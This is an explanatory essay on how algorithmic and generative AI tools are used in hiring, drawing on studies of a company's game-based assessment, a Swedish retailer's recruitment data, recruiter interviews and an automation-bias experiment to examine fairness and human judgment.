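When the software went live in 2018, people were involved at every stage. Candidates played the games, recorded a video interview, attended an in-house day of role plays and interviews, and met a panel of senior managers. HR staff looked at the match scores and rejected candidates themselves instead of letting the software do it. They considered its video analysis unreliable, so they watched the recordings and filled in a standard scoring form. Junior managers assessed candidates at the in-house day, and the senior managers made the final decision.

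Senior managers also used the software's results when they interviewed candidates themselves. HR gave them word clouds of a candidate's dominant traits and helped them turn these into questions. If "emotionality" stood out, for example, a manager might ask whether the candidate's emotions had ever got in the way.

HR wanted to treat everyone alike, so it adopted a fixed cut-off score. MultiCo's own AI team, made up of several data scientists and the people analytics manager, had calculated the score from the pilot. HR staff also told candidates to play the games as naturally as possible because they were "impossible to fake".

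### Arguments over fairness

HR staff began to adjust the fixed cut-off for each programme. The German management programme had so many good applicants that HR could require a score of at least 85%, but the supply programme in Britain attracted fewer people and still had places to fill. Staff also made exceptions for individuals who fell just short. "If it's one percent difference, you can just move her forward," one would say.

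This worried the HR manager, who thought a fair process had to be consistent. She asked the AI team to work out different cut-offs for different programmes, which would stay the same for the whole recruitment cycle. This was a sensible compromise, though a score good enough for one programme could lead to rejection from another.

Managers cared more about whether the scores were right. A sales manager was furious when he couldn't hire his intern, who had done well in the job but scored 30%. The intern took it calmly, saying the result meant he couldn't concentrate, "which is kind of true". The sales manager argued that human assessment should take priority when it conflicted with the score. HR defended the score by appealing to consistency, which often left managers dissatisfied.

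Some managers also feared that choosing people who resembled the same top performers would amount to "cloning people". This objection was awkward for HR, which had promoted the software as a way to increase diversity of thought. Several managers responded by looking for qualities that the software didn't measure. One said he always checked whether candidates took the lead but also let others speak.

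Candidates wanted a chance to show what they could do. Unlike most applicants assessed by hiring software, they received some of their results, but several did not recognise themselves in the descriptions. One complained by email that his results were wrong and demanded that the company delete his data, which the HR manager did. Others felt they had just been "playing a game".

Candidates also found ways to cheat, contrary to what HR had told them. One explained that two people could pass a memory game together by photographing the figures. Another, rejected for a low score, opened a second account with a different email address and scored high. HR rejected him again because other candidates had only one attempt. The decision was reasonable, but if practice could turn a low score into a high one, the games may not have measured a stable trait.

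The AI team believed fairness required everyone to go through the algorithm in the same way. Several months after the launch, the team discovered that one group of candidates had skipped the algorithmic filter and moved to the next stage, and that a recruiter had used the wrong algorithm for a week. The people analytics manager, who had hoped to compare candidates from before and after the algorithm's introduction, now considered the data contaminated. She told HR that "the assessment was not fair there".

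Van den Broek and colleagues analyse these disputes using criteria from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who argued that people see a procedure as fair if it is consistent, suppresses personal bias, uses accurate information, allows corrections, represents the interests of those affected, and fits their ethical values. HR's earlier efforts had mostly dealt with bias. Once people had to set cut-offs and explain rejections, they found that the criteria could conflict. For example, HR could not correct a doubtful score for one candidate without treating that candidate differently from the rest.

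### Whose judgment had failed

In spring 2019 the AI team presented figures showing that human assessors had turned down some of the highest-scoring candidates, including people with match scores of 92%. The HR manager wondered whether the AI assessment worked, and the people analytics manager replied by asking whether the human assessment worked.

HR staff had another case in mind, that of a candidate for the Spanish sales programme who had received an offer although the algorithm would have rejected him for his low scores. He had got through because he was in the group that skipped the filter. An HR professional concluded that "candidate's success is unpredictable".

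Neither case could settle the argument, because a job offer shows only that the assessors liked someone. To find out who was right, MultiCo would have had to see how people performed after it hired them. A weak link between match scores and offers is also limited evidence against the scores. Most candidates who reached the panel had already passed the cut-off, so their scores were probably close together and could not explain much about who got an offer.

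The group that the people analytics manager considered contaminated might have been useful here. Because these candidates had skipped the filter, MultiCo could hire people with low scores and see how they performed, much as Kelan recommends with "wildcards". It would have needed many more such hires to get a reliable answer, and the candidate in Spain declined the offer.

### How the model changed what counted as fair

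Before the software, a manager could defend a decision by showing that it rested on a candidate's ability and not on appearance or manner. Afterwards, HR could also defend a decision by showing that staff had applied the right cut-off. The people analytics manager went further and called an assessment unfair because some candidates had not gone through the algorithm. A candidate who skipped the games and then impressed a panel of managers might consider the same assessment fair.

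In *Is There Fairness in AI?*, van den Broek and colleagues argue that AI crowded out experts' ways of practising fairness in favour of HR's. HR was already responsible for fairness, which gave it a reason to introduce the algorithm. The algorithm's procedures then supported HR's authority, and HR protected them against criticism. This resembles Porter's account of schools, where standardised tests strengthened administrators against teachers. MultiCo's managers still made the final choice, but only among candidates HR had let through.

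People at MultiCo constantly challenged the algorithm's scores, although an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management warns that an "aura of neutrality" makes algorithmic rankings hard to challenge. The sales manager readily said that the algorithm was wrong about his intern, but he still couldn't hire him.

Other organisations may redefine fairness differently. King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) describes research on how 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers talked about using AI in hiring. They could appear cautious about bias while treating fairness as a legal and reputational risk to manage. This differs from treating fairness as consistency, but an employer could meet either standard without finding out whether it had chosen the right people.

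### Whether models and experts need each other

*When the Machine Meets the Expert* describes how the developers first tried to exclude experts' knowledge from the system, then let some of it in, and went on to alternate between excluding and including it. They and the experts eventually arrived at a hybrid practice that combined machine learning with expertise. Van den Broek and colleagues attribute this to mutual learning, in which working closely with the technology made people reflect on how they produced knowledge. The researchers conclude that machine learning and expertise depend on each other.

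They are clearly right that the model depends on people. People have to choose its label and cut-off, and at MultiCo the label itself came from human appraisals. It is less clear that expertise depends on machine learning. The pilot gave HR and managers a reason to question their preference for extraverts, which may have been valuable even if the finding was shaky. But people can learn from a tool without needing it, and MultiCo recruited trainees before it had the software.

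A model can depend on experts without anyone learning from them. *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, an ethnography of an AI start-up, describes a conversation about bringing in radiologists to annotate data. The chief executive asked whether to "plug them in" or hire them full time, and a colleague doubted that the firm would know what to do with full-time radiologists. *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023) warns that developers who use experts mainly to label data miss much of what they know and may contribute to deskilling, the loss of a worker's ability to do a task because a tool now does it. MultiCo's experts had more influence, partly because their employer was paying for the software.

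Despite the apparent tension, the idea of mutual learning is compatible with the later finding that AI crowded out experts' ways of practising fairness. A model can draw on managers' knowledge and still leave them with less say over who deserves a chance. But the word "interdependence" somewhat obscures the fact that one side can lose authority to the other.

A Danish experiment offers some independent support for combining people and software. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports a comparison of candidate lists made by recruiters, by AI, and by both together. Recruiters alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates themselves. However, that software suggested people for recruiters to contact, and recruiters could add anyone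 it overlooked. MultiCo used its scores to remove people, so the managers on its final panel never met the candidates who had failed the games.

### Employers that buy a finished model

MultiCo's type of model is not unusual. An infographic from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) includes software that builds a profile of the ideal employee from good performers. The infographic draws on more than twenty interviews, some with suppliers of recruitment software.

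MultiCo was an unusual customer, though, because it had its own data scientists, thousands of applicants and enough staff to supply a group of top performers. A company with thirty employees has none of these. If it buys a finished model, the vendor has probably already chosen the label, based on people who work elsewhere. The company's managers may still complain about the scores, but the company may employ nobody who can explain how the model produced them or change the model.

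Finished models also spread the same mistakes more widely. Fortune (2026) reports on a Stanford study of racial disparities in hiring algorithms from Pymetrics, whose games measure traits such as risk tolerance, processing speed and altruism. Major employers in finance, manufacturing and technology use these algorithms. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, warned that when one vendor dominates, its "quirks or shortfalls can be present across that entire sector".

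An employer that uses a general language model may skip the training steps. A recruiter can paste in a job description and fifty résumés and ask for the best five candidates. Nobody at the company has to identify its top performers or argue about who they are. The job description and the recruiter's instructions partly replace the label, as does whatever the model has already learned about what makes a good employee.

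People still argue about what counts as good, though perhaps at the company that develops the software. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) draws on the 12 weeks a researcher spent as a member of a team developing a language-model system. It traces how developers and experts in teaching defined "good" performance and divided responsibility between people and the model. A hiring product would raise the same questions, although this system was not built for hiring.

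Some of MultiCo's problems would probably recur with any of these tools. Unpopular programmes would still have places to fill, and managers would still want to hire interns they knew. Mutual learning is less likely with these tools, because at MultiCo it came from working closely with the people who built the model. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to "find me the strongest candidates" is also deciding what success means, but may never have to defend that decision to a colleague.

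## Recruiters and managers who decide whether to follow a ranking

At MultiCo, HR could stop a manager from hiring an intern whose score was too low. Other employers let the recruiter or manager who receives the software's ranked list decide whom to call and whether to look beyond it. One vendor that Dencik and Stevens interviewed wanted people to stay involved in this way because past hiring data might be biased. In a Swedish company, however, diversity fell mainly because of how people used the list.

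### A food retailer in Sweden

In *After the algorithms* (2024), the sociologists Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis studied one of Sweden's largest food retail companies as it moved from traditional to algorithmic recruitment. The company already had a diverse staff and wanted to improve the mix. Bursell and Roumbanis compared the results of the two methods using one large dataset of employment records and another of job applications. Their work was part of a project on Swedish companies that had recently begun to use AI in recruitment. The project ran from 2020 to 2023, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Can AI in job recruitment enhance the inclusion of disadvantaged groups*.

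Bursell explained the two processes in an interview for Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. In traditional hiring, recruiters controlled everything. In the new process, applicants filled in a questionnaire about the mandatory requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each person met the requirements and listed the qualified candidates. Recruiting managers then chose whom to interview. Most of the jobs were at checkouts and in warehouses.

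Algorithmic recruitment reduced diversity, contrary to the company's intention. Applicants with non-European-sounding names, Bursell's main focus, did no worse on the tests than other applicants, and the list included them in proportion to their numbers. But recruiters discarded a disproportionate number of them when choosing whom to interview from the list. Recruiters invited women in proportion to their share of the list.

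The following invented numbers show how this can happen when 1,000 people apply and managers interview 20.

| Stage | Non-European-sounding names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 700 |
| On the software's list | 30 | 70 |
| Interviewed from the list | 3 | 17 |
| Interviewed in traditional hiring | 5 | 15 |

The software lets through 10% of applicants with non-European-sounding names and 10% of the others, so a test of the software alone would find no difference. Of the applicants who get through, managers interview 10% of the first group and 24% of the second. Managers also favour the majority in traditional hiring, but by much less. A manager who fills only a few vacancies a year might never notice the pattern.

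Recruiters at this company discriminated by name, a pattern many field experiments have found. Surprisingly, they were more inclusive when they controlled the whole process than when they chose from a list. Bursell and Roumbanis call this an unintended interaction effect between people and the algorithm.

The study compared numbers and did not identify the reason. Bursell suggested that recruiters may create diversity in the traditional process, though not always in the most meritocratic way. For example, managers might give a chance to people whom current employees recommend, which in a diverse workforce could bring in more applicants with non-European-sounding names. A ready-made list would prevent this. Alternatively, managers may have assumed that the software had already taken care of fairness, and so paid less attention to it themselves. Either explanation would fit the figures. The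 study was also not randomised, so the jobs or workplaces that used the tool may have differed from the rest.

### Judging what an algorithm has judged

Bursell and Roumbanis developed the concept of meta-algorithmic judgment to understand how recruiting managers respond to automation. The term refers to a human judgment about an algorithm's output, such as whether to follow its ranking.

Managers who receive the Swedish company's list have to decide whether to trust the software's assessment of who can do the job and what else should count, rather than work out who is qualified from a pile of applications. Since everyone on the list has qualified, their choice may depend on things the tests did not measure, including the impression an applicant's name makes. MultiCo's managers made a similar judgment when they looked for qualities that the games had missed.

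Roumbanis (2025), in *On the present-future impact of AI technologies on personnel selection*, applies the concept to any expert who must deal with an algorithm's assessment before making a decision about, for instance, welfare, school admission, parole or insurance. The article draws on interviews with 24 expert recruiters about what they expected from AI. All said the main reasons to use AI were human bias and the inefficiency of traditional recruitment. Most thought it would never fully replace human judgment, though a handful expected it to take over the whole process soon.

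Most of these recruiters thus wanted software because people are biased, but expected people to keep making judgments after the software had made its own. The Swedish retailer had this arrangement. Roumbanis also writes of an "exponential increase" in meta-algorithmic judgments. It is plausible that many experts now receive scores, but interviews about opinions cannot measure how fast these judgments are increasing.

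### Recruiters who know what the client wants

The Swedish figures show which applicants managers passed over, but not how the managers would have defended their choices. In *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) asked 42 American recruiters about such choices between October 2020 and August 2021. All did high-volume recruiting, which usually means at least 250 applications per job, and 36 used LinkedIn Recruiter. They were responsible for sourcing, so they influenced who was invited to apply.

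Recruiters usually began with explicit criteria such as job titles, listed skills, education and location. One technical recruiter said he started with the qualities a person would need "to do well in an interview" and worked backwards. If managers liked to see a master's degree and at least two or three years in the technology industry, he limited the search to people who had both. This saved a lot of time, but it meant searching for people who would impress the managers, not necessarily those who would do the job best.

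Some criteria needed more interpretation. A recruiter at an education nonprofit rated candidates' leadership from 1 to 5, based on how selective their past roles were and how many people they had influenced. An after-school tutor got a 2 because tutors typically influence one person at a time, while a student body president had "extraordinary" leadership. He said this was "how we quantify", but when Fernandez Cruz asked for details, he explained that the staff looked at LinkedIn and made their "best guess". They then uploaded the score to the candidate's file, where a colleague could easily mistake it for a measurement.

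Managers also made demands that did not appear in the job advertisement. Eighteen of the 42 recruiters said that management had directly asked them to meet quotas for race and gender. To find Black business graduates, for example, they searched for members of a Black business student association. One recruiter at a healthcare staffing agency, for whom diversity was a performance indicator, said he would "go out and find diversity" if he was missing his benchmarks. American law forbids employers from discriminating by race or sex, and Fernandez Cruz takes no position on whether these practices were lawful.

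Other requests were indirect. A hiring manager filling finance jobs in China, Japan and Singapore asked for people who "would feel comfortable there", which the recruiter took to mean only Asian candidates. Recruiters also used postcodes to estimate commutes, graduation years to estimate age, and profile pictures to judge whether someone had enough "polish" or "maturity".

One legal recruiter said LinkedIn could help her find the best candidate for a job. But if that candidate's profile had a banner supporting Black Lives Matter, she would not send them to interview at a conservative law firm. She defended this as part of matching people to a firm's culture.

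Fernandez Cruz calls this kind of knowledge "process expertise", a term from William Barley and colleagues' study of nurses who coordinated emergency transfers between four American hospitals. The doctors knew more medicine, but they often left the choice of hospital to the nurses, who knew the staff and policies at each one. Recruiters similarly claimed to know how a particular employer hires, information that was unavailable to both the software and the candidate. Fernandez Cruz calls the result a "paradox of fairness". Decisions appear to be based on data because recruiters make them with an AI tool, but they also reflect the recruiters' personal, unsystematic judgments.

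Recruiters had good reasons to anticipate what managers wanted. One said that if a client didn't like the person she sent, "that reflects back on me". Fernandez Cruz interprets departures from the software's recommendations as "algoactivism", Kellogg and colleagues' term for workers' resistance to algorithms. The term fits a recruiter who puts forward a candidate the software has overlooked, but it fits the legal recruiter less well, because she departed from its results to satisfy a client. Her conduct is closer to discipline in Foucault's sense, since she corrected her choices in advance to suit a norm. The pressure came from the client, or only from what she believed about the client, since the law firm might have been happy to meet the candidate.

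Six recruiters kept strictly to the criteria in the job description, seemingly because of their circumstances rather than on principle. One, at a staffing agency, said he "didn't know much about the firm". Their hiring managers also gave them strict guidelines and often wanted to screen long lists of candidates themselves. This left the recruiters with less knowledge and less freedom to favour anyone. Six people are too few to establish that this makes sourcing fairer, and the managers could still apply unspoken preferences when they screened the lists.

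These are the recruiters' own accounts, but they are unlikely to have invented stories about judging candidates by their age or photographs. They probably saw this as a normal part of the job.

### Distrust of matches and data

Recruiters in another study said more about the software itself. For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people between June and September 2020 and analysed the interviews with the 15 who had the most experience of AI tools. Eight of the 15 discussed sourcing software and seven discussed assessments, such as games and one-way video interviews. Most worked in North America.

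Few of the recruiters had formal training in how sourcing tools worked, so they relied on webinars and on what they knew from other websites. A sourcer with 22 years' experience compared the software to a music recommendation service and "liked" profiles to teach it his preferences. After he had liked several people from Google, "it stopped giving me anyone else but Googlers", and he had no precise way to correct it. He still expected the software to improve, and he paid for it himself when his company refused to provide it.

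A technical recruiter, by contrast, used her employer's account and didn't vote on candidates because she worried that her votes would change the matches her colleagues saw. She wrote her own search queries and changed the order of the results to "skirt the AI functionality". But she had noticed that websites were removing the manual search options she needed to do this. Recruiters may therefore have less freedom to ignore a ranking than their employer intends, because the vendor decides which controls to offer.

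She also disagreed with how the software judged matches. In a search for candidates who knew Python, a programming language, it highly ranked someone who had used Python but had never focused on it. In her experience, people who met 75% or 80% of the requirements on paper could thrive in the job, so she searched with few terms to avoid excluding them. Li and colleagues point out that this gave the software less information and made its matches less precise. She then had to look through more profiles by hand, which strengthened her belief that she could do better without the software, even though her understandable distrust of it had partly caused the poor results.

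Other recruiters distrusted the data. The founder of a recruitment firm complained of "a lot of junk data out there", including duplicate accounts and out-of-date contact details. People change jobs, and companies in the same industry use different names for the same role. Sourcing tools also depend on sites such as LinkedIn, which often change how much data they share with outside companies, so a tool that works well one year may be useless the next. Better algorithms would not solve this problem, because even the best ranking method is of little use when the data on candidates is out of date.

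Recruiters may also have wanted to protect their jobs. Recruiters at one large company strongly resisted a new screening chatbot that asked the same questions they did. The vice president responsible thought they probably felt threatened. She told them that they could now ask different questions, but they did not welcome this.

Much of the human judgment in using assessments went into choosing a cut-off score. One talent acquisition manager looked at how many people had completed the test and how their scores were distributed, then picked a threshold that would save enough time. An HR consultant with a background in organisational psychology argued that such scores should add to what recruiters know about a candidate and never serve as a strict cut-off. But an HR analyst said that staff rarely reviewed people in the bottom tier, though in principle they could still advance any of them.

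### Finnish recruiters and the line between person and machine

American recruiters described mixing the software's results with their own judgment, while professionals in Finland tended to separate automated decisions from human ones when they discussed the possibilities and risks of digital tools. The Finnish finding is one of the main ones in Tampere University's *The research of recruitment concerns almost everyone at some point* (2023), an account of a study by Sami Koivunen and three colleagues. They reanalysed 47 interviews with recruiters, managers, software developers and people who put together innovation teams, all from three earlier projects. Koivunen's *Digitalization of Talent Acquisition* (2024) reprints the full article, which identifies 14 tensions and pitfalls in digital recruitment.

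Several of these tensions show why it is hard to keep human and automated decisions separate. The interviewees believed that many candidates would give up if an application took too long or asked questions that seemed irrelevant or too personal. One, who worked for an employment agency in construction, said the agency had to contact interested people quickly because otherwise "they have already run to the next employer". These concerns encouraged employers to use short forms with a few fixed questions. Recruiters still make the decision, but the forms limit what they can know about applicants and can leave them with many similar applications and no good way to choose between them.

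Some organisations never reached the point of deciding whether to follow a ranking. One started building a system to suggest who could work well together, but its project manager said the system had become "maybe more like a databank" and that staff still did much of the work. Tampere University reports that digital tools tend to offer standard solutions although recruitment situations vary widely, and that vendors have incentives to sell products that may not meet an organisation's practical needs.

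Differences between the studies could explain the contrast with the United States, so it would be risky to attribute it to national culture, although Koivunen and colleagues describe Finnish workers as having a high degree of autonomy. Their interviewees had more varied jobs than Fernandez Cruz's recruiters, and some built the tools. They also discussed recruitment chatbots that they had barely begun to use, and it is easier to set clear limits on a tool before it becomes part of the daily routine.

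### What recruiters say and what they choose

The interviews do not show whether recruiters who say they distrust a tool also resist its advice. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, tested this in an online experiment with 694 French professionals involved in hiring at their organisations.

Participants read a job description for an HR manager and two short résumés. One candidate fitted the job exactly, and the other was significantly less suitable, with differences in experience, education, languages and managerial skills. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux then assigned participants at random to five groups. The control group got no advice. Two groups got a recommendation from a human expert, the head of a recruitment agency, and two got one from an algorithm by a fictional start-up called HR Predict. Each source recommended the better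 résumé to one group and the worse résumé to the other. Participants scored both résumés, chose one and rated how trustworthy the advice was.

They said they trusted the human expert more, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. This was true even when the advice was wrong. But their choices did not match these ratings:

| Advice | Chose the less suitable résumé |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Human expert recommended the less suitable résumé | 40% |
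| Algorithm recommended the less suitable résumé | 55.4% |

Bad advice from the algorithm influenced participants more than the same advice from the expert, even though they said they trusted the expert more. When the algorithm recommended the unsuitable résumé, participants on average scored it higher than the suitable one. Good advice from the algorithm did not significantly widen the suitable résumé's lead over the unsuitable one.

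Participants also trusted the algorithm about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. This casts doubt on the idea that recruiters will catch a tool's errors, because they would first have to notice them. Among participants who received the algorithm's bad advice, those with more expertise in recruitment were more likely to choose the unsuitable résumé, while more conscientious people were less likely to.

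Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux call this behaviour typical of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They do not attribute every wrong choice to it, since more than a third of the control group also chose the weaker résumé. Participants may also have reasonably assumed that the algorithm had noticed something they had missed. People who follow advice for that reason rely on it without much trust. Bodó also distinguishes reliance from trust.

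The experiment was limited because participants made one choice between two invented people and didn't have to work with the person they chose. Li and colleagues' technical recruiter had learned to doubt the software after seeing many bad matches, but the experiment gave participants no chance to learn this way. Participants who had already used such tools at work did trust the algorithm's advice somewhat less. The experiment shows that low stated trust is weak evidence of independent judgment, but because of these limits it doesn't show that recruiters who claim to ignore their software are wrong about themselves.

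None of the tools these recruiters and managers described used generative AI, and neither did the two fictional advisers. Recruiters who now ask ChatGPT to compare candidates get written reasons along with a ranking, and those reasons could make bad advice either easier to spot or more persuasive.

### The dispute over discretion

Employers disagree about how much freedom recruiters should have to depart from a ranking. The argument for discretion is that a recruiter may have information the software lacks. An experienced sourcer in Li and colleagues' study found that highly skilled candidates often refused to take his company's assessment. He used an override to ask one of them the questions himself, and said this candidate "was the best hire I made". The technical recruiter's success with people who were a 75% match also supports discretion. But recruiters probably remember their successes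 better than their mistakes, and nobody counted how often an override led to a bad hire.

In one anecdote, however, relying on scores helped an applicant. A talent acquisition manager told Li and colleagues about someone with 20 years' experience who had not had a single interview elsewhere and believed that employers were discriminating by age. The manager's company shortlisted applicants by their scores on an assessment, so no recruiter could reject this applicant first, and the applicant made the shortlist.

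The Swedish study is stronger evidence than either story because it counts outcomes for many applicants. If managers there had drawn names at random from the list, applicants with non-European-sounding names would on average have kept their share of the interviews. This supports limits on discretion at that stage. But the same study found more diversity when recruiters controlled the whole process than when software made the list and managers chose from it, so it doesn't support the general claim that less discretion is better.

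Following the software completely can also reduce diversity. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares a firm's recruiters with several algorithms. Standard algorithms, which learn from past outcomes, increased the hiring yield (the share of selected people who were then hired) but selected a less diverse group than the recruiters did. The recruiters' discretion therefore protected diversity at this firm, although they used it inefficiently, choosing weaker candidates over stronger ones from the same demographic groups. A different algorithm, designed to explore a wider range of candidates, improved both hiring yield and representation. It had no instruction to increase diversity, and it did so even without demographic information. The idea is similar to Kelan's proposal to hire some "wildcards".

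Another possible compromise is to leave the final choice to managers but require an equal number of men and women on the shortlist. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) analysed nearly 800,000 applications to several technology firms and found that this requirement may achieve little, even if managers are not biased. Its effect depends on how similar the manager's preferences are to the software's.

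Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply, and the two groups are equally good on average. A shortlist of five men and five women contains the top 6% of the men but the top 25% of the women, so the men on it will tend to score higher. A manager who values the same things as the software will usually prefer one of the men, while one who values different things will be less influenced by the gap in scores, so the men's and women's chances will be more even.

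Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore propose that the software should look for candidates whom the manager would probably overlook but who are competitive by the manager's own criteria. In simulations, this made hires more diverse by gender without much loss of quality. Real managers might react differently. The recruiters in Fernandez Cruz's study removed candidates they thought a client would dislike, and a manager who receives an unfamiliar kind of shortlist could also remove candidates from it.

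The evidence therefore suggests that human review is not a safeguard in itself, which matters for laws that require human oversight of hiring software. An employer would need to know who was on each list, whom the manager passed over and why, and how the people hired against the software's advice performed. Bursell told Nordic Labour Journal that companies that change their recruitment process must eventually find out what happened afterwards. The Swedish retailer's own records made this possible, but researchers saw the pattern only when they compared the list with the interviews.

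## Recruiters who work with generative AI

A recruiter who receives a ranked list knows that software has made a recommendation. Generative AI often produces a job description, interview questions or a page of notes instead, and the recruiter then makes the decision. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters about how much control they felt they had over such decisions. The interviews took place on Zoom between September and December 2025 and lasted about an hour each.

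To find participants, the researchers searched LinkedIn for active job advertisements and wrote to 560 people who had used generative AI for recruiting work. Forty-one were interested and 19 took part. The other three participants were an acquaintance and two people referred by other participants. Participants had between one and 27 years of experience. Because they all had to have used generative AI recently, the study provides little evidence about recruiters who refused it or gave it up long ago.

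The interviewers asked recruiters to reconstruct their most recent hire, which makes it harder to answer in generalities. Surati and colleagues then coded the transcripts, attaching short labels to passages so they could compare them. They started with 14 labels from earlier research on human control over AI-assisted decisions, added 67 after a close reading of two transcripts, and reduced the total to 54. The coders' agreement reached 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They therefore interpreted the transcripts similarly, but the recruiters may still have described their work inaccurately, and three left out details because of company policy.

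### The invisible architect

The hospital group's search for a payroll clerk can show how generative AI becomes part of a hiring decision. Each use of AI in this example comes from at least one recruiter's account in the study, but no recruiter described the whole sequence.

The recruiter and the manager first discuss the job on a video call. Google's Gemini transcribes the call, sorts the transcript by theme, and drafts the job description, the interview questions and a rubric that interviewers use to score each candidate. A director of recruitment who worked this way said his team didn't have to do much afterwards. But if the manager spent five minutes of the call complaining that the last payroll clerk never answered the phone, the rubric may give "proactive communication" as many points as accuracy with payslips.

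When applications arrive, the recruiter pastes each résumé into ChatGPT with the AI-drafted job description and asks for a percentage match. One participant called this percentage "a helpful tip".

During the interviews, an AI note-taker records the answers. The recruiter asks it to summarise each candidate's experience with payroll software and copies the result into a scorecard for the manager. The full transcript is still available, but one recruiter who forwarded such summaries said people very rarely looked at the transcripts. If a candidate described catching an expensive tax error and the summary omits it, the manager will probably never find out.

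The manager then compares three scorecards and picks someone, but AI drafted the criteria, the questions and the account of the answers. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the decision in ways that recruiters barely notice.

The same director said his team had used an AI-generated rubric without reviewing it. Item seven did not belong there, and the interviewers had asked no questions about it, but it affected how they ranked the candidates. An AI-generated guide can also omit a useful question. For *Who hired this bot?* (2025), published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, Sonja Köhne interviewed human resources professionals, including a recruiting manager who had used AI to prepare an excellent guide to a candidate's competencies. The manager almost forgot to ask what the candidate wanted from an employer because the guide did not include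 that question.

Before they had AI, employers relied on templates and old advertisements, which also shaped decisions without attracting much attention. An AI-drafted rubric may well be better than one a busy manager would improvise. The interviews show that AI drafts can be used in the final decision, but not how often a different draft would have led to a different hire.

Generative AI makes meta-algorithmic judgment harder. A manager at the Swedish food retailer could see who was on the list and who was not, but a recruiter reading a fluent AI-generated summary has no ranking to overrule and will look for missing information only if they already suspect the summary left something out.

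### Control and responsibility

Most of the recruiters said they were in control. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one told the interviewers. The director with the faulty rubric said his team did not use AI for any "real decisions", but elsewhere in the interview he said they used it "just a little bit in the picking". A talent acquisition specialist compared her company's screening tool to a filter and saw no need to double-check whom it removed.

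One senior recruiter went further and used an AI agent, software that carries out a series of tasks by itself. The agent screened applicants and approved about 15% of them, and she could move these "almost blindly" to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent did only what she told it to.

This answer replaces control with responsibility. She would be held responsible for a bad shortlist, but if she never looks at the other 85%, she can't notice a good candidate among them. Her employer could truthfully say that a human is accountable for every rejection, although no human has considered most of the rejected candidates.

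Other participants were more aware of AI's influence, so "invisible" is too strong a word for it in their case. A second director of recruitment acknowledged that people would "lean on" information from AI when making decisions. Another recruiter used AI for notes but didn't trust it at all for screening.

### Pressure to adopt

Many recruiters first described their use of AI as a personal choice, but then gave reasons that left them little choice. One said that using AI more productively would be a corporate goal for the next year, and that each member of her team had to look for ways to use it more. Another said the company was asking them to use it. Recruiters also saw colleagues closing cases faster. One director believed companies that didn't use AI were "gonna die".

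Targets like these discipline recruiters in Foucault's sense when they make AI use a norm against which managers compare staff. A recruiter can meet such a target without improving or speeding up hiring. Staff also pressured one another to use AI. One colleague asked a chief executive when the company's ChatGPT account would be ready because "we need it", and the chief executive wondered whether they did need it.

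Applicants added to the pressure. Recruiters believed that people who used AI to apply no longer checked whether they were eligible, and one complained of salespeople applying for a content editor's job. Many recruiters responded by using AI to filter the applications.

### Skills lost and gained

A recruiter with one year's experience said she was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT because she wanted to always be able to do her job without it. When the interviewers asked which tasks she should not give to AI, she could not think of any. Another recruiter used ChatGPT to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand. She knew that training would teach her more, and said she was "just reading from a prompter". A chief executive no longer wanted to read résumés by hand because it was like reading a book.

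Surati and colleagues interpret these accounts as evidence of deskilling, especially among junior recruiters. They count the ability to decide deliberately when to use AI among the skills at risk. But the chief executive's reluctance to read résumés doesn't show an inability to read them, and someone who started a year ago may never have learned the skill. The interviewers also worded a question about deskilling to make it easier to admit, which may have encouraged people to agree. A test of what recruiters can do without AI would be stronger evidence.

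Some recruiters had learned from AI. One used ChatGPT to write complicated Excel formulas and explain why they failed, and could now do a lookup by herself. The recruiter who read from a prompter also asked AI to explain unfamiliar technologies in plain language. This helped her talk to candidates, who would hang up if she mispronounced a product's name. She learned enough to hold a conversation but perhaps not enough to judge the answers. Another participant thought new recruiters might take fewer notes but have "an entirely new book of skills".

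### Modest gains

One director said AI saved "60% of your day", and the recruiter with the screening agent said it helped massively. Others complained that they spent the saved time making AI useful. One wrote two-paragraph prompts for things she could have worked out herself in the same time. Another still searched LinkedIn by hand because it led to better candidates. Many of Köhne's interviewees had hoped to spend the time they saved with candidates, but they left it unclear what they did with it.

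Surati and colleagues conclude that recruiters are working harder for marginal gains and worse hires. Their evidence for worse hires is thin. One talent acquisition specialist made both the claim that no company had greatly increased its placements and the claim that overuse of AI was causing high turnover. SHRM reports that the average cost and time per hire rose over the three years to 2025, as the use of generative AI grew. That fits the recruiters' complaints, but many other things could have caused these increases.

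### The loop of suspicion

The recruiters described a cycle in which each side's use of AI gives the other side a reason to use more:

1. Applicants paste a job advertisement and their résumé into a chatbot and ask it to make the two match.
2. Applying now takes less effort, so people apply for more jobs, including unsuitable ones.
3. Recruiters who can't read all the applications filter them with AI, which gives applicants another reason to match the advertisement closely.
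4. Many résumés now look perfect, so recruiters become suspicious of perfection. One treated words in bold type as a "yellow flag".
5. Recruiters stop relying on documents and go by "gut instinct", "vibe checks" and their sense of who will fit the company's culture.

Recruiters also used AI to polish résumés. One had seen agency recruiters do this before sending candidates' résumés to clients, but the candidates then disappointed in the interview. When a manager suspects an applicant of using AI, it may therefore have been the recruiter who used it.

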